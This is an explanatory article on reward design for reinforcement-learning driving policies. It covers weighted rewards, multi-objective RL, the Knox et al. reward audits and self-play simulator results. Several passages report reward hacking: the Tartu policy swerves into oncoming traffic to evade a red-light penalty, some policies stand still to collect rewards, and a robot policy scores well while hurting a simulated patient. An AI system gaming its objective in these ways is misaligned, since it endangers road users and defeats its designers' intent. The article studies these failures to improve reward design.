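# Ethical problems of single-reward driving policies and the case for multi-objective reinforcement learning

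## How a vehicle learns to drive from reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trying actions and receiving a numerical score, called the reward, for the results. In driving, the program learns a policy, which is a rule that turns what the vehicle observes into steering, acceleration and braking. Today the policy is usually a neural network. Engineers write the reward rather than the policy itself, and training searches for the policy that collects the most reward.

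A car should reach its destination, hurt nobody, follow the traffic rules and give its passengers a tolerable ride. If the reward combines these aims into one number, a gain on one can offset a loss on another, and the car isn't penalized for ignoring an aim the engineers forgot. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps a separate score for each aim and makes the trade-off between them an explicit decision that people can inspect and dispute. It is harder to say whether this also produces better driving than a single, carefully designed reward.

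### One short drive

A car approaches a pedestrian crossing on a residential street, and a woman stands at the kerb. Suppose the driving software makes one decision a second. The *state* is everything about the present moment that affects what happens next, including the car's position and speed, where the woman stands, and the road markings. The *action* is what the car does in that second, which for simplicity is either to drive on or to brake. The *policy* gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

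The car receives a *reward* after each action. Suppose it earns 1 point for every second it moves forward at normal speed, 0 for a second spent braking or standing, and −100 for a collision, which ends the drive. Over four seconds, driving straight on earns 1, 1, 1, 1. Stopping for the woman and then moving off earns 1, 0, 0, 1.

The *return* is the sum of these rewards. Engineers usually shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1:

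G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄

With γ = 0.9, driving on has a return of 3.44 and stopping has a return of 1.73. But if the woman steps out and the car hits her in the second second, the return is 1 − 0.9 × 100 = −89. Training maximises the *expected* return, the average over everything that might happen, so if the chance of hitting her is p, driving on has an expected return of 3.44 − 92.4p. This is higher than the return from stopping when p is below about 1.85 per cent, so the best policy under this reward would drive on at a one per cent risk of hitting her. The threshold results from the values 1, −100 and 0.9, without any engineer having decided that a one per cent risk was acceptable.

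The discount factor, γ, determines how much future rewards and penalties count in training. Xiaomi EV's *DriveZero* (2026) uses γ = 0.99 for a policy that makes five decisions a second. A collision ten seconds away is fifty steps off, so it counts 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent, as much as an immediate one. With γ = 0.9 it would count half of one per cent as much, and training would give the policy almost no incentive to avoid it yet.

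Formally, the drive is a Markov decision process. Kiran, Sobh and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, define this by a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R. The optimal policy π* has the highest expected discounted return from every starting state:

π* = argmax over π of E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

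The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. The mathematics also requires the state to be known. This is not true for real cars, whose cameras cannot see through a parked van, for example. Researchers call such a process *partially observable*, meaning that the policy must act on incomplete information.

A policy trained from scratch acts more or less at random at first, so this stage takes place in a simulator. After each batch of simulated drives, the algorithm raises the probability of actions that led to a better return than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. It usually gets the expected return from a *value function*, a learned estimate of the return still to come from a given state. The algorithm must also keep trying unfamiliar actions, or it would never learn that braking early can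 increase the return.

### Several aims in one number

A reward for real driving needs to cover more than forward motion and collisions. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) sorted the terms researchers had used into four categories: safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. The simplest safety terms subtract a fixed penalty after a collision. Others penalise a short *time to collision*, the number of seconds before two road users would collide if both kept their current speed and direction. Designers commonly use distance covered or speed as a proxy for progress. Comfort terms penalise hard acceleration or jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The traffic-rule terms mostly covered staying in lane and under the speed limit.

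Most of the designs in the review simply added the terms up. Others gave each one a weight first:

r = w₁ × safety + w₂ × progress + w₃ × comfort + w₄ × rules

Suppose each metre of progress adds 0.1 to the reward, while each unit of jerk subtracts 0.05, each metre from the centre of the lane subtracts 0.5 and a collision subtracts 100. In one second, the car covers 10 metres with a jerk of 2, positioned 0.3 metres off centre. Its reward is 1.00 − 0.10 − 0.15 = 0.75. In another second, it covers 9 metres with no jerk, equally far off centre, and its reward is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. Because the learning algorithm receives 0.75 both times, it cannot distinguish the faster, jerkier second from the slower, smoother one.

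Trading speed against smoothness is fairly harmless, but the collision term is part of the same sum. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision lowers the expected reward by 0.1, the same amount that driving one metre adds.

### Keeping the objectives apart

A *vector reward* leaves the addition out. For the jerky second above it would be (0, 10, −2, −0.3): no collision, ten metres, two units of jerk, 0.3 metres off centre. A *multi-objective Markov decision process* is an ordinary one in which R returns such a list of n numbers in place of one. States, actions and transitions stay as they were. Each policy π then has a vector of expected returns, one for each objective:

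V(π) = (V₁(π), V₂(π), …, Vₙ(π))

Two numbers can always be compared, but vectors such as (3, 1) and (1, 3) have no natural order. "The best policy" therefore has no meaning until somebody supplies a rule for comparing vectors, such as a set of weights, a ranking of the objectives or a minimum level for each.

Some policies can be compared without deciding how much each objective matters. Policy A *dominates* policy B if A is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. Someone who cares only about these objectives has no reason to choose B. The policies that no other available policy dominates form the *Pareto front*, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Moving from one point on the front to another always means doing worse on at least one objective.

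Tracking parts of the reward separately does not by itself make training multi-objective. The value function in *DriveZero* has eight channels, including one each for hard events such as collisions, reaching the goal, and comfort. Xiaomi's engineers add the channels together before they update the policy, and they note that this is equivalent to training on the single total. The channels help the value function learn and help engineers see where a return came from, but the trade-offs between objectives are still made inside the reward.

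### Four ways past the parked vans

To illustrate the Pareto front, suppose a car comes to a row of parked vans, and someone may step out from behind one. The car has four ways to pass.

| Way of passing | Serious injuries per million passes | Seconds lost per pass |
|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 10 | 0 |
| Slow down | 2 | 4 |
| Crawl | 1.8 | 20 |
| Wait for the street to clear | 0 | 120 |

As returns, where higher is better, the four options are (−10, 0), (−2, −4), (−1.8, −20) and (0, −120). Each option in the table causes fewer injuries than the one above it but loses more time, so none dominates another and all four lie on the Pareto front. A fifth option, braking late and hard, might cause 3 injuries and lose 6 seconds. Slowing down causes fewer injuries and loses less time, so braking late can be ruled out however much one values a second.

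The front therefore excludes bad options but doesn't determine which of the rest to choose, and these can trade time for safety at very different rates. Over a million passes, slowing down instead of keeping speed prevents 8 serious injuries and adds about 1,100 hours of travel time. Crawling instead of slowing down prevents another 0.2 injuries and adds about 4,400 more hours. Waiting prevents the remaining 1.8 injuries, with a delay of two minutes at every row of vans.

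### What makes a policy ethically questionable

One column of that table covers injury to whoever steps out, and the other covers the passenger's time. Keeping speed therefore puts a stranger at risk to save the passenger four seconds. Imposing risk on others for a small gain is the clearest form of ethically questionable driving.

A vehicle can also behave unethically by breaking rules that other people rely on. A car that rolls through a stop sign may hurt nobody for months, but drivers on the crossing road pull out because they expect it to stop. A policy can also distribute risk unfairly without changing the total number of injuries. If it always leaves more room beside lorries than beside cyclists, it protects its own passengers at the expense of cyclists, who have no bodywork to protect them.

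These ethical problems arise in ordinary driving. A well-known type of puzzle about self-driving cars asks whom a car should spare when it must hit one person or another. Such moments are rare, whereas a car sets its speed and its distance from others every second. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each pass ten rows of vans a day makes 36.5 million passes a year. Nearly all of these passes are uneventful, but on the invented figures they cause 365 serious injuries a year if every car keeps its speed and 73 if every car slows down.

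Keeping speed past parked vans is questionable but not necessarily wrong. Human drivers do it too, and a car that stopped for two minutes at every row of vans would block the street and might tempt the drivers behind to overtake dangerously. The table does not include that risk.

### Where reinforcement learning is in use

Most driving systems that plan a path directly from camera images still learn mainly by imitating recorded human driving, which *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) describes as the dominant training method. The recordings contain few of the situations that follow a mistake, so small errors can grow once the car leaves the paths that human drivers took. Reinforcement learning lets the policy learn from the consequences of its own actions. Researchers use it either to train a policy from scratch in a simulator or to refine one already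 trained by imitation. *SimWAM* (2026), a paper on one such driving model, takes the second approach and presents reinforcement learning as a way to optimise driving quality directly, since imitation reflects it only indirectly.

Rowe and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from images took too much computation for large networks, so they used it on a small policy that receives the positions of road users as plain data, and then trained the camera-based network to copy that policy. *DriveZero* takes a similar approach on a large scale, training for about 21 hours in up to 196,608 parallel simulated worlds on 96 graphics processors, with no human driving to imitate. Xiaomi has since put a version of the small policy on a few vehicles in real traffic, after training it with self-play, in which copies of the policy also drive some of the other cars.

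The robotaxi company Waymo also trains its driving system by reinforcement learning in simulation, with rewards and penalties for its actions, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). A second AI system, the Critic, evaluates the driving for safety, compliance with traffic law, smoothness and comfort, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Neither post gives a formula or a weight. The reward does not fully determine what a Waymo car does, because a separate onboard layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws before the car follows it.

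Tesla trains its network on video of human driving, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. Electrek reported that the company's release notes for version 14.3 of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which a human driver must supervise, also mention an upgraded reinforcement learning stage. The notes for version 14.3.4, which Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026) dates to 15 June 2026, repeat this. According to the copy of the notes in TeslaMagz's *V14.3 (2026.2.9.6) Software Update*, Tesla improved the handling of small animals partly by "adding rewards for better proactive safety". That line does not specify how large the rewards are or how they are weighted against a few seconds of delay. Xiaomi is an exception among companies with cars on the road because it published its reward in full. Outsiders who want to examine a driving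 reward mostly have to use academic ones.

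## Auditing what a single reward prefers

A reward is a formula, so anyone who has it can calculate the return of an imagined drive before training begins. If a drive that ends in a crash has a higher return than one in which the car stays parked, training will push the policy towards the crash. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight checks for finding such errors. They applied them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of the rewards in full. This took a lot of correspondence, because only one of the ten papers had completely described its reward, discount factor, time steps and stopping conditions.

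A reward *prefers* one drive to another if it gives the first a higher return. Knox and colleagues treat unsafe shaping, a wrong order of preference, a wrong tolerance for risk, and loopholes as faults in the reward. Their other four checks only produce warnings about missing aims, double counting, tuning by trial and error, and incomplete descriptions.

### Rewards for driving habits

Reward shaping adds reward to guide learning rather than to measure a desired outcome. A car rewarded only for arriving may drive at random for thousands of attempts without earning any reward. Designers therefore also reward habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane.

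Lane-centring can conflict with the real objectives. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the reward subtracts 0.5 points a second for each metre from the centre and adds 0.1 points for each metre of progress. A car that moves over by one metre for four seconds to give a cyclist room loses 2 points, as much as it gains from 20 metres of progress. Real objectives can also conflict with each other. For example, rewarding fuel savings could discourage a burst of acceleration that avoids a collision. If the weights are right, a policy that trades one real objective for another improves the overall result, but a policy that trades a real objective for lane-centring can make it worse.

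Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 papers clearly used shaping and two more arguably did. Some designers penalised changing lanes, deviating from straight steering or having the turn signal on. Min and colleagues' 2019 reward gave 0.5 points for an overtake and subtracted 0.25 for a lane change and 10 for a collision, so forty overtakes with one lane change each offset a collision. Knox and colleagues examined ten rewards in full. Eight of these were clearly shaped, and none of those eight papers separated the shaping from the rest of the reward.

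There is a safe way to give hints. The designer assigns each state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential between one state, s, and the next, s′:

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole drive, the intermediate potentials cancel. If the potential is zero at the end, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. Every drive from that state receives the same amount, so the hints cannot change which drive has the higher return. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed that this kind of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proves that it preserves the whole ranking for drives without a time limit that share the same distribution of starting states. If the potential is minus the distance from the lane centre in metres, and γ is 1, the car loses one point by moving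 out a metre and regains it by moving back, however long it stays out beside the cyclist.

Recent designs still mix penalties for harm with hints that guide learning. *How to Brake?* (2025), a paper on ethical emergency braking, penalises collisions in proportion to the relative speed of the vehicles. As hints, it also penalises a short time to collision and a small distance to other vehicles, and its reward is a weighted sum of all the terms. The policy receives these extra penalties at every step it spends close to another vehicle. They are not changes in a potential, so the guarantee for potential-based shaping does not cover them.

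Shaping can also fail to make learning easier, which is its purpose. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) tested Roach, a popular planner with a reward for desired speed, position and heading, on routes in the CARLA driving simulator. The score was the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction. Quadrupling the simulated driving used for each policy update lowered the score with the Roach reward from 34 to 2. The car had learned to stand still on many routes, which still earned it reward for position and heading. With a simpler reward based on completing the route, the same change raised the score from 21 to 38.

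### Crashing or staying parked

People find it hard to score a drive, but they can often say which of two drives is better. Knox and colleagues compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with leaving the car parked. They assumed that everyone would choose the parked car over a certain collision. They could calculate the comparison for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine ranked the crash above staying parked.

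One of the seven comes from the 2017 paper by Dosovitskiy and colleagues that introduced CARLA:

r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

Here Δd is the progress in metres, Δv is the change in speed in km/h, and Δc is the change in collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1. Δs and Δo are the changes in how much of the car overlaps the pavement and the opposite lane. On a one-kilometre route, a car that reaches 60 km/h and crashes halfway earns 500 points for distance and 3 for speed. It loses 2 for leaving its lane and 0.00002 for maximum collision damage, for a total of about 501. A parked car earns 0. The penalty for leaving the lane is 100,000 times the penalty for maximum collision damage, and the formula has no term for injuries.

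The same check can reveal less dramatic errors. Suppose a reward equals the proportion of the route completed. One taxi service always drops its passengers off halfway, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before departure. Both receive the same average reward, but most passengers would prefer the second.

The reward that Jaeger and colleagues proposed in place of Roach's can also score a crash higher than staying parked. It gives 100 points for a complete route, and a collision ends the drive and deducts 1 point, so a car that crashes halfway can score up to 49. Jaeger and colleagues wanted the best possible policy to complete the route without infractions. Their reward achieves this, because a crash halfway forfeits the remaining 50 points, but it ranks bad drives in the wrong order.

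This might not matter if people always decided separately whether the car should drive at all, but the question can also come up partway through a trip. Suppose the car has completed half its route when thick fog comes down. If it pulls over for good, it keeps 50 points, but if it continues and crashes after another quarter of the route, it ends with 74.

### How many kilometres between crashes

All driving carries some risk, so a reward has to do more than rank a certain crash below staying parked. The risk-tolerance check looks for the *indifference point*, the probability p of a successful drive at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

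p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash) = G(parked)

If completing a 10-kilometre route earns 100 points, staying parked earns 0 and a collision deducts C points, then a crash halfway returns 50 − C. With C = 20, the crash returns 30, so even a certain crash scores higher than staying parked. With C = 200, it returns −150, and the equation gives a break-even point of p = 0.6, or three completed drives for every two crashes. The completed drives cover 30 kilometres and the crashed drives cover 10, which makes one crash every 20 kilometres.

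Knox and colleagues give the general formula for the distance between crashes as (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length. On this route it simplifies to C/10 kilometres, because the car earns 10 points per kilometre and the penalty C has to cancel the points earned since the last crash.

| Collision penalty | Return of a crash halfway | Distance per crash at which driving and parking tie |
|---|---|---|
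| 20 | 30 | No tie: crashing halfway beats parking |
| 200 | −150 | 20 km |
| 2,000 | −1,950 | 200 km |
| 10 million | −9,999,950 | 1 million km |

Only two of the nine published rewards passed the crash-or-park comparison, and both still favoured driving over parking at very high crash rates. Isele and colleagues' 2018 reward for crossing intersections gave 1 point for success, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. A successful crossing returned 0.8, a crash −10.1 and waiting until time ran out −1. Attempting the crossing and waiting have the same expected return when the probability of success, p, is 0.835, or roughly one crash in six attempts or every 110 metres. LeTS-Drive, published by Cai and colleagues in 2019, had a collision penalty of at least 500 points, but driving and standing still tied at about one crash per kilometre. Its routes were only 40 metres long, and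 standing still until the time limit lost 120 points.

For comparison, the team estimated how often drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as these drivers and still be acceptable. The calculations depend on assumed route lengths and speeds, and one of the rewards was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. But only enormous errors in the assumptions could close a gap this large.

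*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) distinguishes between victims, with a reward of −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. It gives 25 for arriving and −15 for leaving the road. If a parked car scores 0, a policy that arrives three times for every five collisions with pedestrians or cyclists scores the same as staying parked. This calculation omits the reward's speed and progress terms and the separate risk controls that safe reinforcement learning normally adds, so the trained policy may be far more careful than these rewards alone would make it.

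### Why collision penalties stay small

A penalty of 10 million points makes it hard for an untrained policy to learn to drive. Suppose the policy crashes halfway on nine drives out of ten. With a 20-point penalty its expected return is 37, so driving scores better than staying parked and the policy gets practice. With a 10-million-point penalty its expected return is about −9 million, and it quickly learns to stay parked. Even a policy that crashed on only one drive in a thousand would have an expected return of about −9,900. The policy has correctly learned that it is too dangerous to drive, but it cannot improve without moving. Jaeger and colleagues give this as their reason for keeping the final penalty small.

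Knox and colleagues accept that this happens but object to solving it by changing the true reward. They think the true reward should reflect the risk people would tolerate on real roads and stay the same as the policy improves. A separate, temporary shaping reward can offset most of the collision penalty early in training and then shrink to zero. On the invented route, it might begin by adding back 9,999,980 points per crash, which leaves an effective penalty of 20. Engineers could also start from a policy that already drives fairly well.

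The team proposed this but left testing it to future work. One result from Jaeger and colleagues suggests that starting conditions do matter. When they added separate rewards for comfort, speed and time to collision in CARLA, the car tended to stand still. In nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded drives, scenarios start at the human driver's speed, so the car cannot avoid driving. There, the same kind of reward, with twice the training data, raised the score by about 2.5 points out of 100.

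Even with gradual shaping, training would have to estimate the most important part of the return from very few crashes. At one crash per million kilometres, a crash occurs once in 100,000 drives of 10 kilometres.

Designers can also penalise excessive caution directly. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets a large collision penalty meant to outweigh everything else. It rewards correct stops and subtracts an equal amount for unnecessary ones. Designers then have to define an unnecessary stop. If the car stops for a woman at the kerb and she decides not to cross, a careless definition would penalise the stop even though she might have crossed.

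### Looking for loopholes on paper

A loophole is a way of earning reward that defeats the reward's purpose. To find one, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a bad habit in a trained policy. The auditor takes a drive that shows the habit, makes the smallest change that removes it, and compares the returns of the two drives. If the drive with the habit earns more, the reward probably contains a loophole. An auditor can do the same with imagined habits before training.

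If a reward gives the car 1 point for each metre it gets closer to its destination and subtracts nothing when it moves away, the car can collect points forever by circling a roundabout. A lap that brings it 30 metres closer and then takes it 30 metres further away earns 30 points. If the reward also subtracts a point for each metre the car moves away, the lap earns nothing. The corrected reward is another example of potential-based shaping, with the negative of the distance to the destination as the potential.

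Rewards for a target speed need a similar check. At a red light the target is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward without any risk of a collision. If lights are red most of the time, a car that also stays stopped on green collects nearly as much as one that drives perfectly. Policies trained on the Roach reward did learn to wait at green lights. An auditor should also question the small bonus for every time step without a collision, listed in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), because a parked car collects it too.

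### Warning signs

A missing aim can be easy to spot. For example, a reward for progress with no term for comfort permits any amount of hard braking. Double counting is harder to notice. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward that penalizes both collisions and repair costs. Damage to the car counts under both penalties, but a pedestrian's injuries count only under the first, so the overlap gives extra weight to protecting the car.

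All eight teams that described their design process tuned the reward by trial and error. They chose a weighted sum, trained a policy, watched it drive, and adjusted the weights or terms until they were satisfied. A collision penalty set this way may just be the number that helped one algorithm learn in one simulator. It may not reflect how bad anyone thinks a collision is, and it may have quite different effects after longer training or on other roads. Knox and colleagues accept such tuning only when designers are adjusting a separate shaping reward, or when they are correcting the true reward because watching the policy has changed their view of what good driving is.

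Designers can't easily guess which wrong weights will do damage. In a traffic simulation, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found that policies did worse on the true objective when the penalty for lane changes was too low, but not when the penalty for acceleration was too low. The lane-change problem also appeared abruptly as the models became more capable, so a test on a small model could have missed it.

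### Putting a price on everything

Weights are hard to choose partly because distance, injuries and jerk have no common unit. Knox and colleagues suggest using money, so that the return of a drive would be the expected change in net profit for everyone it affects, including people outside the car.

Governments use the *value of a statistical life* to price small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $116 to avoid a one-in-100,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $11.6 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used that $11.6 million figure for 2020. At that value, a driving policy would lose $11.60 of reward for a one-in-a-million risk of killing somebody.

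Listing a reward's weights as prices makes its hidden trade-offs easy to see. In the earlier example of the parked vans, keeping speed saved four seconds per pass and caused 8 more serious injuries per million passes than slowing down. If an hour of the passenger's time is worth $18, four seconds are worth 2 cents, or $20,000 over a million passes. Keeping speed then scores higher only if a serious injury is priced below $2,500. Few people would defend that price, but a reward with weights in arbitrary points could imply it without anyone noticing.

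One objection is that the value of a statistical life comes from what people would pay to reduce risks to themselves, but the pedestrian behind the van has not agreed to sell her safety and receives none of the 2 cents. Willingness to pay also rises with income, so poorer neighbourhoods would get more dangerous driving unless the same figure applied to everybody. A single figure fixes this, but the total still does not show who bears the risk.

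Some aims cannot be converted to a single scale. Knox and colleagues point out that penalties for breaking the law include fines, time lost in court and possibly imprisonment, with no obvious way to convert between them. Even with a perfect conversion, the car would run a stop sign whenever the time saved was worth more than the fine, although other drivers rely on it to stop.

Most of these objections apply to any weighted sum, because a sum in points also trades injury off against other objectives and ignores who bears the harm. Using money at least lets outsiders compare the price put on injury with the one their government uses, but it doesn't justify adding the objectives together.

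### Rewards since the audit

The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues found many of the same faults. The simplest collision penalties were the same for a low-speed scrape as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Nine of the papers had no term for comfort, and none adjusted the reward to the driving context, such as road type or weather. Two penalised hard braking, which a car may need in order to avoid a collision. But the review covers several papers that Knox and colleagues had already audited, including those on CARLA and LeTS-Drive, so it is only partly independent evidence that the faults persisted.

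Newer papers are better evidence. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds. A stretch gets −5 if the car collides with anything or strays more than half a metre off the drivable area, regardless of the speed or who is in the way. The design is otherwise more careful than a plain sum, because it multiplies progress by factors for comfort, speed, lane position and time to collision, so poor driving reduces the reward for moving forward. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) compares a simple reward, for reaching the goal without colliding or leaving the road, with a complex one that adds terms for lane position, speed and reversing. The complex version raises the collision coefficient from 0.5 to 3, but it also brings back much of the shaping that Knox and colleagues criticised.

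A low collision penalty can be deliberate. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask et al. (2026) draw the collision weight at random between 0 and 1 to fill their simulator with different kinds of drivers. Each waypoint earns 0.25 points. Random weights are reasonable for simulated traffic, but a policy for a real car would need a weight that somebody had chosen and could defend. These few papers show that the faults still occur, but not how common they are.

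### Automating the audit

Language models now do some of the trial and error, writing a reward as code, training a policy on it, and revising the code after examining the result. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared such methods on simulated robots. In one task, scratching a patient's itch, a policy scored well on the benchmark's own reward while pressing on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. In *Causal Reward World Models* (2026), which covers 20 tasks for robot hands, policies earned high reward while failing the task under 10.4 per cent of the rewards from one method and 4.7 per cent of those from another. Neither study involved driving.

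Abouelazm and colleagues found no method for validating driving rewards other than the checks by Knox and colleagues, and considered searching for loopholes by hand impractical for a task as complex as driving. Checking how a reward ranks outcomes is easier to automate. CARD, one of the methods in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, tests whether each new reward ranks successful attempts above failed ones.

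Muslimani and colleagues measure how closely a reward agrees with a person's ranking of drives. P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. Without ties, the coefficient is (P − Q)/(P + Q), which is 1 for full agreement and −1 for a complete reversal. In their driving example, a successful drive returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A policy that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 4, so it ranks above staying parked under this reward. Someone who would rather stay parked than accept a 10 per cent risk of crashing disagrees with the reward on one of the six pairs formed by these four options, which gives a coefficient of 0.67.

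In a study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners were 41 per cent more successful at picking rewards that produced good policies when they had access to the coefficient. The task was a small artificial problem about hunger and thirst, far simpler than driving. The coefficient also gives every disagreement the same weight, so a reward that permits a 10 per cent risk of crashing can score as well as one that ranks two harmless drives wrongly.

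Gu (2024), in *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, proposes to examine the driving problem and its reward with model checking, in which software searches the possible states of a mathematical model for violations of a stated rule. Before training, this search can show whether any sequence of actions reaches the destination without a collision. It cannot detect that a rule, such as leaving room for cyclists, is missing. In Gu's earlier experiments, the computing time for an exhaustive search also grew exponentially with the duration of the drive, which limits the method to short manoeuvres.

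## What policies trained only on reward do in traffic

Checking a reward on paper shows which drives score highest, but training doesn't always find the drive with the highest return. A trained policy can therefore drive harmfully because the reward omits the harm, because the reward penalizes it too lightly, or because the policy failed to learn to maximize the reward. The first two are faults of the reward. The third calls for more training, a larger network or a more varied simulator.

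Comparing returns, the method used to find loopholes, can also distinguish these causes. Suppose a car rolls through a stop sign. If the reward has no term for stop signs, it omits the harm. If the penalty for rolling through is 0.1 points and the time saved earns 0.2, the penalty is too small. If the penalty is 5 points and the car still rolls through, the policy has not learned to avoid it.

The experiments that allow this comparison all took place in simulation. The other road users were copies of the policy, simple programs, or recordings of real people, which could not react to the car.

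### 1.6 billion kilometres among copies

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving policy trained at Apple without any recordings of human driving. The simulator, Gigaflow, ran 38,400 worlds at once with up to 150 road users in each, and a single neural network controlled every road user, from pedestrians to lorries. In under ten days on one eight-processor machine, the policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving. The team estimated the cost at under $5 per million kilometres, or less than $8,000 for the run.

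The reward is the sum of nine terms. Reaching a waypoint or the destination adds 1 point. The other terms cover collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration, lane position, speed, reversing, crossing a stop line on red, and a tiny penalty for time spent moving. A collision subtracts a random amount between 0 and 3 points, plus 0.1 points for each metre per second of speed. At 36 km/h, the collision penalty is therefore between 1 and 4 points, equal to the reward for reaching one to four waypoints. The penalty is no larger for hitting a pedestrian than for hitting a car.

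For each road user, the simulator draws most of the reward weights at random and gives them to the policy as an input, a method known as reward conditioning. This produces cautious drivers, drivers likely to run red lights, and a few willing to drive against the traffic. Since each driver receives only its own weights, the policy has to learn to cope with other drivers whose behaviour it cannot predict.

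The team then tested the policy on three public benchmarks without further training. It scored 93.8 out of 100 on nuPlan, compared with 92.2 for the previous best system, and 92 on a set of long CARLA routes, compared with 83 for the best competitor. In Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recordings, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios. The team reviewed these collisions and judged that only five were both the policy's fault and avoidable. In Gigaflow, with every driver set to be cautious, the cars averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. Copies of the policy drove all the other cars in that test, so the figure is weak evidence of how often it would crash among human drivers.

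A policy can also score highly on a benchmark while breaking traffic law. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that nuPlan does not count red-light violations, while CARLA penalises them nearly as much as hitting another vehicle.

Gigaflow's reward also favors running a red light when the wait is long. Its discount factor is 0.999 for each step of 0.3 seconds, so waiting reduces the value of all later reward. Suppose a car expects 4 more points and the penalty for running the light is 0.5. Waiting 10 seconds loses only about 0.13 points, but waiting a minute loses about 0.73, so the car does better by running the light if the risk of a crash is small enough. The designers limited red lights to 10 seconds in training, which left the penalty too small for long waits but kept the policy from encountering them and learning to run the light. They found that the trained policy also waited at the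 longer lights in the benchmarks. They attribute this to the policy being reactive, meaning that it chooses each action from what it observes at that moment.

### Driving round the red light

Sisask et al., at the University of Tartu in Estonia, followed Gigaflow's approach, aiming to eventually put the policy in a real car. They trained it on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 kilometres of lanes. The network they studied more, a Transformer, had about a tenth as many parameters as Gigaflow's and collected 57 years of driving experience. For testing, they set every reward weight to its highest training value.

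On three sets of CARLA routes, the Transformer scored 29, 17 and 23 out of 100, while Gigaflow scored 93, 99 and 92. The Transformer collided with vehicles and pedestrians at broadly similar rates to Gigaflow, but it lost most of its points by breaking traffic rules and failing to finish routes.

Sisask et al. watched 110 of the policy's red-light violations. In about 84 per cent, the car had crossed the stop line before the light turned red, which many drivers would not call running a red light. CARLA counts this as a violation if the car has not fully entered the junction, but the training reward penalised only touching the line while the light was red.

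The remaining 16 per cent were reward hacking. The simulator represented each traffic light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction. The car swerved into the oncoming lane, drove round the end of the line and entered the junction on red without a penalty. The reward penalised contact with the line but did not penalise entering the junction on red, which is what endangers people.

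The reward penalises driving the wrong way, but only lightly. At its highest weight, this penalty is about 0.25 points for each second a car faces against its lane, while the penalty for crossing the line on red is 1 point. A car that avoids the red-light penalty by detouring through oncoming traffic for two seconds would therefore lose half as many points. Sisask et al. suggest an additional penalty for driving through a junction on red, whichever lane the car uses. They could not explain why Gigaflow, which as far as they could tell modelled traffic lights in much the same way, had hardly any red-light violations.

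The reward had no penalty for running stop signs. The Tartu map doesn't distinguish them from yield signs, which are far more common in the city, so the team treated both as yield signs. In 62 per cent of the 117 stop-sign violations they watched, no other vehicle was present or the car had no need to interact with one. In another 24 per cent, the car stopped for someone but in the wrong place. In the remaining 14 per cent, it drove on and created a dangerous situation. The reward did not penalize near misses either.

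Other failures look like poor learning. The car left its planned route in 45 per cent of the CARLA scenarios, often when stopped vehicles blocked the way to the next waypoint, even though reaching waypoints was its main source of reward. It also stopped halfway through tight turns that it had room to complete, perhaps because the Tartu map had few such turns. In Waymax, it often drove too close to the road edge and either hit it or turned away so sharply that its rear end hit it. This happened even though the test used the highest penalty for hitting the edge.

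### Rules the policy picked up without being told

Driving policies can learn to follow some traffic rules without any reward for doing so. Sisask et al. built 128 scenarios on the Tartu map in which the car started in the wrong lane for its turn. The car changed lanes before turning in all but one. For right turns, it usually changed lanes almost as soon as the scenario began, but for left turns it waited until one to three seconds before the turn, which is later than most driving instructors would recommend.

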